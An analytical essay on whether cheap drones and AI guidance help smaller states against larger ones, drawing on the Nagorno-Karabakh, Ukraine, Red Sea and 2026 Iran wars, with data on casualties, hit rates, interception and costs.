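Azerbaijan had converted about sixty An-2s, Soviet-era crop dusters, to fly by remote control. It sent some toward Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track them, they revealed the radars' locations. Azerbaijan then attacked the radars with loitering munitions and with missiles that home in on radar signals, while Turkish equipment jammed those still working. TB2 drones could then search for tanks, trucks and soldiers.

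Some of Armenia's older missiles could not track small targets, and some could not reach the altitude at which TB2s flew. Systems were poorly linked, so a radar might detect a drone but no suitable launcher could use the information. Armenian commanders also placed air defenses too far forward and moved troops in large groups, in the open and in daylight. They were slow to disperse or camouflage the troops even after the danger was obvious.

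By the study's test, this looks like an offensive advantage, because drones and loitering munitions helped destroy the defenses systematically. Calcara and colleagues reply that air defenses in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same models, so the difference must lie in the two armies and their equipment. Later events partly support this explanation, since drones became less effective once Russian jammers and newer Buk and Tor missiles were in use, but there were too few of these to prevent Armenia's defeat.

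Drones didn't replace infantry either. The most important battle was for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and over cliffs to reach it. Fog then kept the drones from helping, and the attackers fought some 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets with grenade launchers, anti-tank missiles and artillery. Armenia surrendered soon after the city fell.

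Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenia is poor evidence that cheap weapons help weaker states. The two countries spent about the same on defense in 2000, but gas revenue and economic growth let Azerbaijan spend more than three times as much as Armenia by 2020. Azerbaijan also had Turkey's help with drones, jamming, artillery and planning, and some sources say Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Armenia was losing and had strong reason to try cheap drones, but it turned to ballistic missiles.

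Azerbaijan's $2.2 billion defense budget was small by great-power standards, but it was enough to dismantle an air defense network that included long-range Soviet S-300 missiles. Drones may have made this kind of air campaign affordable for a middle-sized state while widening its lead over a poorer neighbor. That would fit Horowitz's dual-use scenario, in which middle-sized states gain most. But Azerbaijan's money and allies also supported the rest of its army, so we can't tell from this war how much of the victory came from drones.

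AI had very little to do with how the TB2s performed in these three wars. Remote pilots flew them, which is why jamming mattered so much. Terminal guidance could make jamming less effective, but it would do less to protect a large, slow drone from radar and missiles.

### What three wars can and can't settle

The study's best evidence comes from changes within each war. TB2s did badly in Libya until Turkey supplied air defenses and jamming, and Turkey lost much of its advantage at Idlib when Syrian soldiers put away their phones. These comparisons are more convincing than the general claim that skill explains success, because it is easy to call the winner more skilled after the fact. Adoption capacity theory has the same problem.

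It is also hard to say which side is stronger when foreign help counts as strength. The GNA was the weaker side until Turkey intervened, and then it became the stronger. If a patron's support always counts toward a side's strength, a victory won with foreign drones can never count as a victory by a weak state. Still, the Libyan evidence shows that drones alone weren't enough, and that a weak government can recover if another state provides the rest of the military system.

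Most of the information came from news reports, official videos and open-source analysis. Calcara and colleagues compared several sources for each claim but warned that evidence from recent wars could be biased or wrong. They studied how the campaigns went but did not cover their wider strategic effects. Their test of whether drones narrow the gap between weaker and stronger sides is close to a test of parity, but it provides much less evidence about cost imposition.

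The study's biggest limit is that it covers MALE drones of the current generation, in small numbers (24 in all for the GNA and about twenty for Turkey at Idlib). One argument it sets out to test is that attackers can send more cheap drones than a defender can shoot down, but none of the three wars seriously tested this. The theory assumes that a defender who finds a drone can usually destroy it, which stops being true once the defender runs out of interceptors.

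The attrition figures from Libya don't apply to cheap drones. Losing 22 of 24 TB2s is disastrous for an owner with no patron to replace them, but an army expects to lose an FPV drone every time one hits its target.

Within those limits, the argument has held up well. TB2s did not last in Ukraine against a large army with modern defenses. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) lists large strike drones such as the Bayraktar as the first weapons Ukraine had to give up.

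In Ethiopia, by contrast, the government used drones against rebels who had none. Tigrayan forces were advancing on the capital in late 2021, but they soon retreated after the government began hitting their convoys with newly acquired Turkish, Emirati and Iranian drones. The drones plausibly helped save the government. *Deadly skies* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) notes that it still had to negotiate with the rebels, and concludes that the use of drones led to long and deadly wars. Both the government's survival and its failure to win outright fit the 2016 judgment that governments would find drones most useful against domestic opponents.

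### How Horowitz came to believe in precise mass

Horowitz's view had started to shift before the war in Ukraine. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) called drone warfare one of the century's most important security developments and cited Azerbaijan's armed drones as "arguably" a recent success. By late 2024, according to GPS World's *Drones at war*, Horowitz was writing in Foreign Affairs about an era of precise mass. He later told Lindsay that the fighting in Ukraine, the Red Sea, and between Israel and Iran "definitively" showed that the character of warfare had changed.

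Horowitz's earlier and newer arguments are mostly about different weapons, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. In 2016 he meant drones that return after firing, while the newer argument is about attritable weapons, such as one-way attack drones. Horowitz and Kahn still describe MALE drones as suited to operations against militants and others without sophisticated air defenses, which is close to his view ten years earlier.

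However, in 2016 he and his co-authors did not foresee states using small explosive drones on a huge scale, though they did expect militant groups to use them as precision weapons. They thought drones would become important in wars between states by getting faster, stealthier or better coordinated, but the slow, simple Shahed became important through numbers. Many others made the same mistake. The Berkeley researcher Cameron Tracy, in *Beyond the Hype* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), cites a 2023 article by Dominika Kunertova which found that most analysts had concentrated on large Predator-style drones and missed the small, cheap ones.

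The sceptics have changed their views less. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) used research on radar engineering and air defense to assess whether current or next-generation drones could defeat the defenses of their day. They again rejected the common view that drones favor the attacker, but were more cautious about the future. The article appeared in the same year as their study of the three wars, too early to cover the mass use of small drones.

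The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) examined military, commercial and one-way drones in Ukraine and doubted that they amounted to a revolution. It found that Ukraine was the better innovator but that Russia quickly copied what worked, including FPV attack drones. The Hoover Institution cites the military analyst Michael Kofman, who similarly cautions that drones increase attrition but don't win wars by themselves.

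The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disagrees, arguing that several trends in Ukraine, including precise mass and the growing difficulty of maneuver, together meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, meaning that new technology has changed how armies fight and forced lasting changes in how they organize. That definition does not require weak states to gain on strong ones. Carnegie could therefore be right about the revolution even if Calcara and colleagues are right that the side with more money, better defenses and more capable allies usually benefits most.

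## Battlefield evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use cheap drones by the million, which nobody did in Libya, Syria or Nagorno-Karabakh. Their war is therefore the best test so far of what small, expendable drones can do against a large state.

In early December 2026, neither side was close to winning. *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe saw "virtually a strategic stalemate" in which Russia was getting little for its effort. Russia still demands the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that its army has failed to capture, and Ukraine refuses to give them up.

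Russia's autumn offensive centered on Dobropillia, a small town important to the defense of the whole Donbas, but had not broken through by the start of December, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). Farther north, a Ukrainian operation lasting several months had pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometers. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) calculated that Russia had a net loss of only about 7 square kilometers in the Donbas in the last week of November, its sixth straight week of net losses there. Russia took twice that much near Kharkiv in the same week.

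Russia is doing better in the air. On November 7 it fired 36 ballistic missiles and Ukraine shot down only four, according to *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת* (נבות, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet.

### How many casualties drones cause

Ukraine's Defense Ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. Rushton (2026) compares the drone figure of 32,739 for September with the Ukrainian General Staff's count of 46,230 total Russian losses that month. By these numbers, drones caused about 71 percent of Russian losses in September.

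The ministry wants to show allies that the drones they fund are effective. It also runs a reward system in which units earn points for each verified kill and exchange those points for more drones and other equipment. Units have to submit video, which government specialists check, so they can't simply invent results. But the rewards encourage them to film and claim every hit, and two crews may claim the same wounded man. Artillery shells carry no cameras, so the ministry probably has a more complete record of casualties from drones than from any other weapon.

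Other estimates are similar. The French Institute of International Relations found that the drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to around 80 percent in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, give 75 to 85 percent for the zone along the front line. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, doubts that these drones would matter as much elsewhere. Even he puts their share at up to 70 percent for some parts of the front, in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025). The agreement makes these estimates more credible, though they may all depend on the same Ukrainian officials and units.

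Russian drones do similar damage. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, cited a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert who said that FPV attacks along roads caused 70 percent of the injuries treated at one medical facility near Pokrovsk. One facility near dangerous supply roads can't represent the whole army, but the figure shows that Russia also fights this way.

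Drones can cause a high share of casualties without making the war deadlier. If a drone kills a soldier whom a shell would otherwise have killed, the drones' share rises but the total stays the same. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian losses rose from 253,000 in 2023 to 430,000 in 2024, when Ukraine began mass-producing FPV drones, but Russia was also attacking for most of 2024. In 2025, drones caused most of the casualties, but the total fell slightly, to 418,000. Russia also captured 31 to 34 percent more territory than in 2024, because it had replaced massed assaults with small groups that slipped between Ukrainian positions.

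There is better evidence that drones make wounds more dangerous. Euromaidan Press estimates that about three Russian soldiers were wounded for each one killed in 2022, but only about 1.3 by 2025. Drones can find and attack the wounded and the vehicles that come to collect them, which would explain much of the change.

Russian losses then reached a record 68,104 in November 2026, according to the General Staff figures in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. Drones were only part of the reason. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian corps defending the Dobropillia area, which attributes part of the increase to Russian orders that require commanders to take a place by a set date and don't let them stop a failing attack.

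Fog seems to make Ukraine's drones less effective. On November 13, Russia attacked toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. According to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before. An assault should have given the drones more targets, so the 36 percent drop suggests that fog protected many of the attackers. Two days are weak evidence, but Russia often attacks in bad weather, which suggests that its commanders have also noticed that drones are less effective then.

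### How often an FPV drone hits

Estimates of FPV drone hit rates vary widely, mostly because people count different things. *Engines of war* cites a RUSI estimate of how many drones reach their targets. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, uses reports from Ukrainian units. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025, published his team's results in War on the Rocks.

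| What counts as success | Success rate | Source | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone reaches its target | 20–40% | RUSI, in *Engines of war* | Depends on access to Ukrainian units |
| The drone is "effective" | 20–50% | Ukrainian sources, in *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* | Units want to show results |
| The drone hits the intended target and explodes | 43% of flights | Jajcay | One team; he left disillusioned |
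| The same, counting missions the team had to turn down | 20–30% | Jajcay | As above |
| The drone disables a heavily protected armored vehicle | About 7–10% | Ukrainian special operators, in *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* | Selected data from one group |

The bottom row is based on an average of 10 to 15 drones per vehicle. Russian crews fit these vehicles with metal screens and rubber layers and carry soldiers with shotguns. At $500 each, 15 drones cost $7,500, far less than any armored vehicle, so FPV drones are cost-effective even when most of them miss.

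For FPV drones, the number of flights is a bigger problem than the price. *Modeling the Lethality* simulates an army's campaign to disable 450 armored vehicles against an enemy with good drone defenses. In a pessimistic case, an FPV succeeds 14 percent of the time and a military-grade loitering munition 44 percent. The army would need about 3,200 FPVs, for roughly $3.8 million, or about 1,020 loitering munitions, for $41.9 million. The probabilities are educated guesses, and the costs exclude crews and supply. The FPVs are still much cheaper, but they require about three times as many flights, and each drone usually needs its own trained pilot.

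This suits Ukraine's situation better than most because its crews typically work 10 to 15 kilometers behind a front that hardly moves, and trucks can bring them more drones. A small force on a distant island could not count on a stable front or resupply by truck.

### What AI adds when the radio link fails

A radio-controlled FPV drone is most likely to lose its signal as it dives at its target, because hills and trees block the link and the drone gets closer to any jammer on the target. Two common methods keep the attack going, and only one of them uses AI.

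The other is fiber-optic cable, which the drone unwinds as it flies and which nobody can jam. But a 50-kilometer spool that used to cost around $300 now costs about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent. The price rise hurts Russia more because it relies more on cable. Shorter spools cost less but limit the drone's range.

Terminal guidance does part of the same job as cable for much less money. A TFL-1 module costs $50 to $100, according to RBC-Ukraine, so a $350 drone fitted with one would cost at most $450, compared with $2,850 for a drone with a long spool of cable.

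The 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare provides the best-known estimate of the benefit: autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. This estimate didn't come from a trial with similar crews and targets. It may also exaggerate the improvement, because its starting point is lower than most of the rates in the table. Fog, nets and faulty warheads can still cause a strike to fail, even with the software.

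The module would be worth buying even if it worked much less well than that. A $350 drone that hits 20 percent of the time costs $1,750 per hit. Adding a $100 module lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises above about 26 percent. At 70 percent, the cost would be about $640. Each hit would also take fewer flights, which may help because Ukraine is short of pilots.

It is harder to find out how many drones carry the software. Auterion, a US-German company, said in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of that year. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly four million uncrewed systems that Horowitz and colleagues estimate Ukraine produced in 2025. Ukrainian companies also make their own modules, so the true share was higher. By July 2026, the journalist David Axe described adoption as widespread and wrote that AI had "largely solved" the jamming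 problem that troubled Jajcay (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026).

Drones already caused around 80 percent of casualties in 2025, when AI guidance was only starting to spread among FPVs. Low prices, large numbers and human pilots, rather than AI, must explain most of that.

AI may matter more to the strikes Ukraine now makes farther behind the front, where a radio link is harder to maintain. As AI guidance spread to mid-range drones in 2026, ISW confirmed the locations of 41 such strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones*. ISW thought the strikes had slowed Russian advances across the theater. The American-supplied Hornet, one of the drones used for them, costs less than $10,000 to produce. Even a $500-class FPV with terminal guidance, the Vyriy 15, reportedly hit Russian supplies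 110 kilometers away (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*).

The rise in strikes fits Axe's view that AI on mid-range drones could be decisive, but Ukraine was also making more of these drones and destroying the Russian radars and jammers that would have stopped them. The ISW figures don't show how much of the rise came from each of these causes.

Drones that choose their own targets are still rare, and almost all of AI's contribution so far comes after a person has picked the target. But McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting within a few years.

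### Operation Spider Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. Agents had smuggled the drones into the country and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks then carried close to the bases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise missile carriers, and caused $7 billion in damage. Two US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would repair them.

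Each government had a reason to prefer its own number, but the counts also measured different things. The SBU counted every aircraft it had hit, whether or not it could fly again. Satellite images can show a burned-out bomber but may not show a hole in a wing. About ten aircraft destroyed is the safer estimate, which is still a serious loss because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers it lost.

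Even at $5,000 each, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 in total. The harder requirements were about a year and a half of planning and a network of agents inside Russia. Money alone can't buy these, and Ukraine can't easily use them the same way again. Spider Web therefore shows what a skilled intelligence service can do with cheap drones, but it is weaker evidence of what the drones would do for a state without such a service.

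AI played a supporting role. Pilots controlled the drones remotely through Russian mobile phone networks, and the SBU said that software could fly a drone along a planned route if the drone lost its signal. Surprise and the short distance to the targets mattered much more, since the trucks had already carried the drones past Russia's air defenses.

The raid on Russia's bombers did expensive damage for very little money, but Russia's air campaign continued. The campaign now relies heavily on one-way attack drones and ballistic missiles, which can be launched without those bombers.

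### Gerans and interceptor drones

Russia got its first Shaheds from Iran and now builds its own version, the Geran. Petriv's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* cites Ukrainian Air Force officials as saying that about 5 percent of Russian drones reached their targets in the first quarter of 2025 and about 15 percent did from April to June. The Air Force has reason to understate the rate to get credit for the drones it stops, but also to overstate it to persuade allies to send more air defenses.

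The other 85 percent included interceptions, drones that jamming sent off course, and Russian decoys with little or no explosive. Horowitz and Kahn write that defenders in Ukraine in early 2026 often stopped up to 80 percent of a barrage, which suggests that at least a fifth sometimes got through.

A small change in this rate makes a big difference to the defender. If the success rate of 1,000 drones rose from 5 to 15 percent, the share that Ukraine stopped would fall only from 95 to 85 percent, but hits would rise from 50 to 150, tripling the damage.

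Ukraine's best alternative to expensive Patriot missiles has been the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that rams a Geran or explodes next to it. By the earlier figures, the defender spends about $10,000 to stop a drone that costs roughly $35,000, which undermines the common claim that cheap drones always favor the attacker. A rich state could also buy enormous numbers of interceptors at these prices.

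Most of the saving comes from cheap manufacture and from using drones where armies once used missiles. AI can help in the last seconds, when a pilot watching through a small camera has to steer the drone into a fast-moving target.

Russia has responded with jet-powered Gerans, which are much harder for propeller-driven interceptors to catch. According to Jomini of the West, Russia launched 917 one-way attack drones in the last week of November 2026, the fewest in 14 weeks, but more of them were jets and a larger share got through. A few days later, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It* mentioned the first interception of a jet-powered Geran-5 by an AI-powered drone. The interceptor came from Perennial Autonomy, a company linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. One success, announced by a government-backed outlet, doesn't show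 that Ukraine can intercept jet-powered drones routinely.

Even so, the jet-powered Gerans show that cheap interceptors forced Russia to change its drones. A jet engine presumably makes each Geran more expensive, which erodes the low cost that made the weapon attractive.

The 32 ballistic missiles that got through on November 7 show how much Ukraine still depends on expensive weapons, such as the Patriot, that it can't make itself.

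### How Russia adapted

Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, visited Ukrainian units and described in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) how Russia narrowed Ukraine's lead in small drones. In 2024 Ukraine built what soldiers called a "wall of drones", a belt about 30 kilometers deep in which it could systematically attack Russian forces. Russia then began using drones in much the same way.

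Russia also uses drones to find Ukrainian drone pilots, jammers, radars and command posts, then hits them with artillery, glide bombs and fiber-optic FPV drones. These attacks push Ukrainian pilots back from the front, so their drones can't reach as far. The Rubicon Center, a specialized Russian drone organization, hunts drone operators and electronic warfare teams in particular, according to Forces News.

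Groups of two to five Russian soldiers try to slip between Ukrainian positions under sheets that hide their body heat. A commander watches them through a drone and directs them by radio. If enough of them get through and the weather turns bad, others follow quickly on motorcycles and buggies. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones could now hit vehicles up to 20 kilometers from the front.

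Watling judges that these tactics had become better at killing Ukrainians by 2025 but still wasted much of Russia's strength. Russia relies on infantry to advance, yet gives them little training or chance to gain experience. Kaushal likewise finds in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russia has made lasting improvements in finding and hitting targets but has no coherent way to get its army moving again.

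Russian drones also make it hard for Ukraine to supply its troops. In January 2026, they were systematically attacking Ukrainian supplies up to 100 kilometers behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine now sends many deliveries by ground robot. Its Defense Ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation trips by robots in January 2026 and 31,769 in November. Operators drive most of these robots remotely, so the robots reduce the danger to soldiers without needing much AI.

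Russia also improved an older weapon, the glide bomb, an ordinary bomb fitted with wings and satellite navigation. Aircraft can release it from well behind the front. Ukrainian jamming used to throw many of these bombs off course.

Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how journalists at Texty, a Ukrainian outlet, measured the change in bombing accuracy by counting craters in satellite images. Soldiers mostly shelter in buildings and tree lines, so a bomb that lands in an open field has probably missed. In one area in June 2025, Texty found 704 craters, 285 of them outside fields. Bombs falling at random would have left about 218 there, so the actual number was 1.3 times that. In another area between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5. The two areas may have had different kinds of targets, and Texty didn't know where the pilots were aiming, but the improvement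 is probably too large to be due to chance.

The likely cause is a better antenna, not AI. The Kometa antenna receives satellite signals through several elements and can combine them to cancel out a jammer. Russia was using four-element versions before 2024 and had 12-element versions by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence says a 16-element version is in mass production.

Ukraine's drones also became less effective when Russia adapted. The FP-1, a mainstay of Ukraine's long-range attacks, went through "a long and steep decline" before its maker saw signs of recovery, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. Davis calls this short-lived advantage the Red Queen effect. It favors whichever side can keep making changes, and Russia has proved better at that than many people expected in 2022.

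### Bronk's objection and the reply

Bronk accepts that small drones have fundamentally changed how infantry fight, but he objects to treating Ukraine as a model for other wars, especially a war between the United States and China.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has air superiority, so aircraft have mattered less than in most modern wars. Both armies also lost many of their tanks and best units early on, and neither has managed a large combined attack since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry push slowly through minefields along a thinly held front of more than 600 miles. Soldiers moving slowly near a fixed line are ideal targets for cheap, short-range drones. An army that controlled the air could attack the drone crews and their supplies, and might avoid this kind of fighting altogether.

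Ukraine also turned to drones because it was short of soldiers and other weapons, particularly artillery shells. Watling writes that when American politics interrupted military aid, Ukraine invested heavily in "a method which delivered results and was under its control". On this view, drones account for such a large share of casualties partly because of these shortages.

The timing supports Bronk on one point, since the front had already stopped moving much by the end of 2023, before Ukraine mass-produced FPV drones. Mines, artillery and air defenses created the stalemate, and drones later took over much of their role in maintaining it.

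Horowitz and colleagues, writing in mid-2026, reply in effect that drones have become more than a substitute for shells. A drone can fly 100 kilometers to find a moving supply truck, which a shell can't do. Ukraine can't match Russia in conventional weapons or soldiers, yet it began regaining land in 2026, including 78 square miles in five days in February. Horowitz and colleagues credit these gains largely to more drones, longer ranges and better coordination.

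The February gains are weaker evidence than they appear. SpaceX had just cut off Russian units' unauthorized use of its Starlink satellite internet, and ISW thought at the time that Ukraine was taking advantage of the disruption. If so, an American company's decision may have mattered as much as the drones.

Russia's behavior is stronger evidence against the argument about shortages. Russia had more artillery and soldiers than Ukraine, as well as glide bombs, and still adopted FPV drones on a huge scale. It probably wouldn't have done so if drones were only a substitute for scarce artillery. Its larger stocks of older weapons also didn't get it through Ukraine's defenses.

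Bronk's point about the air still holds despite these replies. Ukraine's drone crews can work because Ukraine's surface-to-air missiles mostly keep Russian aircraft from flying over them. Many of these missiles came from the Soviet Union or Western countries, and they are some of the most expensive weapons in the war. A state that bought only cheap drones would not have this protection.

### Denial, with expensive help

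The war offers little evidence that low-cost AI brings smaller states to military parity with large ones. Ukraine regains small areas, but it can't drive out the Russian army, which still holds about a fifth of the country, and it can't stop most Russian ballistic missiles.

The case for denial is much better. Russia tried again in 2026 to take the rest of the Donbas with a larger army and budget, and so far it has failed. Cheap drones are one of the main reasons, because Russia can't gather vehicles near the front without losing them. But Watling's account of badly trained Russian infantry suggests that a more competent large army might have done better against the same drones.

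Ukraine did not collapse when American aid was interrupted, which suggests that the drones it made at home were holding back a much stronger enemy. Drones seem to have slowed Russia while other weapons were scarce, but Ukraine still lost ground faster in 2025 than in 2024.

The evidence for denial is clearer at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its explosive boats and missiles drove much of Russia's fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, which the boats can now reach too. Keeping the fleet in port helps Ukraine export the grain that pays for part of the war. Remote operators steer most of these boats, so low cost and clever design also contributed more to this success than AI did.

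The evidence is strongest that cheap drones can impose costs on a large state. Ukrainian long-range drones forced nearly all the major refineries in central Russia to cut or stop production in spring 2026, removing about a quarter of the country's refining capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia's billion-dollar air defenses*. A Ukrainian officer estimated that 20 to 30 percent of drones get through.

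When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, about 10 arrive, according to RUSI findings reported in dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones*. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives. That is no longer cheap, though a refinery that stops working for weeks can lose far more.

Russia imposes the same kind of cost on Ukraine by constantly attacking its power plants, substations and bridges. Ukraine's economy is much smaller than Russia's, so the country can keep fighting only because other countries pay. In June 2026 the European Union was completing a loan of €90 billion to Ukraine, of which just €6 billion was for drones.

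## Battlefield evidence from the Red Sea and the 2026 Iran war

Russia never won air superiority in Ukraine, so that war can't show how well cheap drones work against an opponent that has it. The United States usually has air superiority, and since 2023 it has fought two opponents armed with Iranian drones, first the Houthis in Yemen and then Iran itself.

### The Houthi campaign against shipping

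The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. Over about two years they attacked more than 100 ships with drones, missiles and explosive boats. Four ships sank, mostly from hits by missiles and explosive boats rather than flying drones. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024 as shipping companies sent vessels around southern Africa, which adds roughly ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe.

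US warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired at them. The Navy used about $1 billion worth of missiles, and former Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro testified that replacing them would cost more than $2 billion, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026).

Between March and May 2025, the United States also bombed more than 1,000 targets in Yemen. The bombing destroyed launchers and a major fuel terminal, while the Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones worth about $30 million each. Oman then arranged a truce in which the Houthis stopped attacking American ships and the United States stopped bombing. The truce did not cover other countries' ships, and the Houthis sank two of them that July. They paused their attacks only after a ceasefire in Gaza in October.

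The Houthis, who govern part of a very poor country, kept much of the world's merchant shipping out of the Red Sea for nearly two years. They could not stop the US Navy from sailing there, but the United States had little reason to keep fighting for a route that merchant ships could avoid. The same weapons could do much more harm in the Persian Gulf, because ships there have only one way out.

### From the first strikes to the December standoff

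On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American operation, Epic Fury, aimed to dismantle Iran's security apparatus, including its missile production and navy, and to keep Iran from ever acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American forces. By March 4 it had declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The strait is 34 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, and about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil passed through it before the war.

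The ceasefire of April 7 stopped most of the fighting but did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. On June 17 Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades, but it lasted only three weeks. Iran attacked merchant ships in early July, and the United States soon resumed its blockade. Trump declared the ceasefire over while the two governments kept talking through Oman, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026).

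Fighting and talks alternated for the rest of July. On July 27, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Oman and Qatar were trying to broker a deal over the strait. Two days later, American forces carried out a "heavy wave of strikes" after Iran targeted them (Korte, 2026, Stars and Stripes). A second truce followed, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither truce had led to a lasting agreement.

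In early December the United States and Iran were still blockading each other, although Trump says the war is effectively over. Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that a US aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone on November 29 as it tried to lay mines. The next day Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, called the American blockade an act of war and said Iran was prepared to break it.

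### What Iran launched

Published counts of Iranian launches differ because they cover different dates and targets.

| Count | Dates | Targets covered | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles | February 28 to March 3 | All countries | US Central Command |
| 930 drones and 269 missiles | First four days | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain | The four governments; CSIS added up their reports |
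| About 2,150 drones and 880 missiles | March 1 to 8 | Gulf states | CSIS, from official reports and open sources |
| 94 drones and 33 missiles a day | Days 5 to 16 | All countries | Payne Institute |
| About 4,400 drones, including those fired by Iran's allies | February 28 to April 7 | All countries | Washington Institute |
| 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles | February 28 to April 8 | UAE only | UAE defense ministry |

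The first count comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as reported by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The CSIS figures are from *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* and *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026). The totals for March 1 to 8 are calculated from the 1,422 drones counted for the UAE, which were 66 percent of all drones in the CSIS data. The Payne Institute's daily averages appear in RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*. The largest total is from the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*, by the Iran specialist Farzin Nadimi. Aletihad (2026), an Emirati newspaper, published the ministry's count.

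All the sources agree that launches fell quickly. If Cooper's count and the Washington Institute's total are both right, Iran and its allies fired almost half of their drones in the first four days. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that by the end of the first week, drone launches had dropped by 83 percent and ballistic missile launches by 90 percent. American and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers and stocks, and the deaths of Iranian leaders may have disrupted orders. CSIS also thinks Iran may have been saving weapons for a longer war.

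But the launches never stopped. The UAE's totals imply no more than about 24 drones a day between March 9 and 31, then about 35 a day from April 1 to 8. Janes (2026) reported that ballistic missile attacks on the UAE increased at the end of March. By the Washington Institute's count, Iran and its allies launched about 137 drones on the day of the ceasefire, after more than five weeks of bombing by two of the world's best air forces.

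According to the Institute, Iran managed this by hiding drones in tunnels, civilian buildings and rough terrain, and by launching from many small sites instead of a few large ones. Iran also shifted its targets from well-known landmarks, such as high-rise buildings, to airports, fuel tanks, radars, ports and parked aircraft, where a single hit could do more damage.

### How many got through

Defenders stopped about 90 percent of the 4,400 drones, according to the Institute, so roughly 440 got through. National figures are less complete.

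| Country | What Iran sent, March 1 to 8 | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 85 percent drones | 93 percent of drones and 92 percent of ballistic missiles in the first days |
| Kuwait | Drones and missiles in nearly equal numbers | 80 to 90 percent, in CSIS's summary of Kuwaiti and Emirati reports |
| Saudi Arabia | About 85 percent drones | The government published interceptions but not launches |
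| Bahrain | Many drones | The government published interceptions but not launches |
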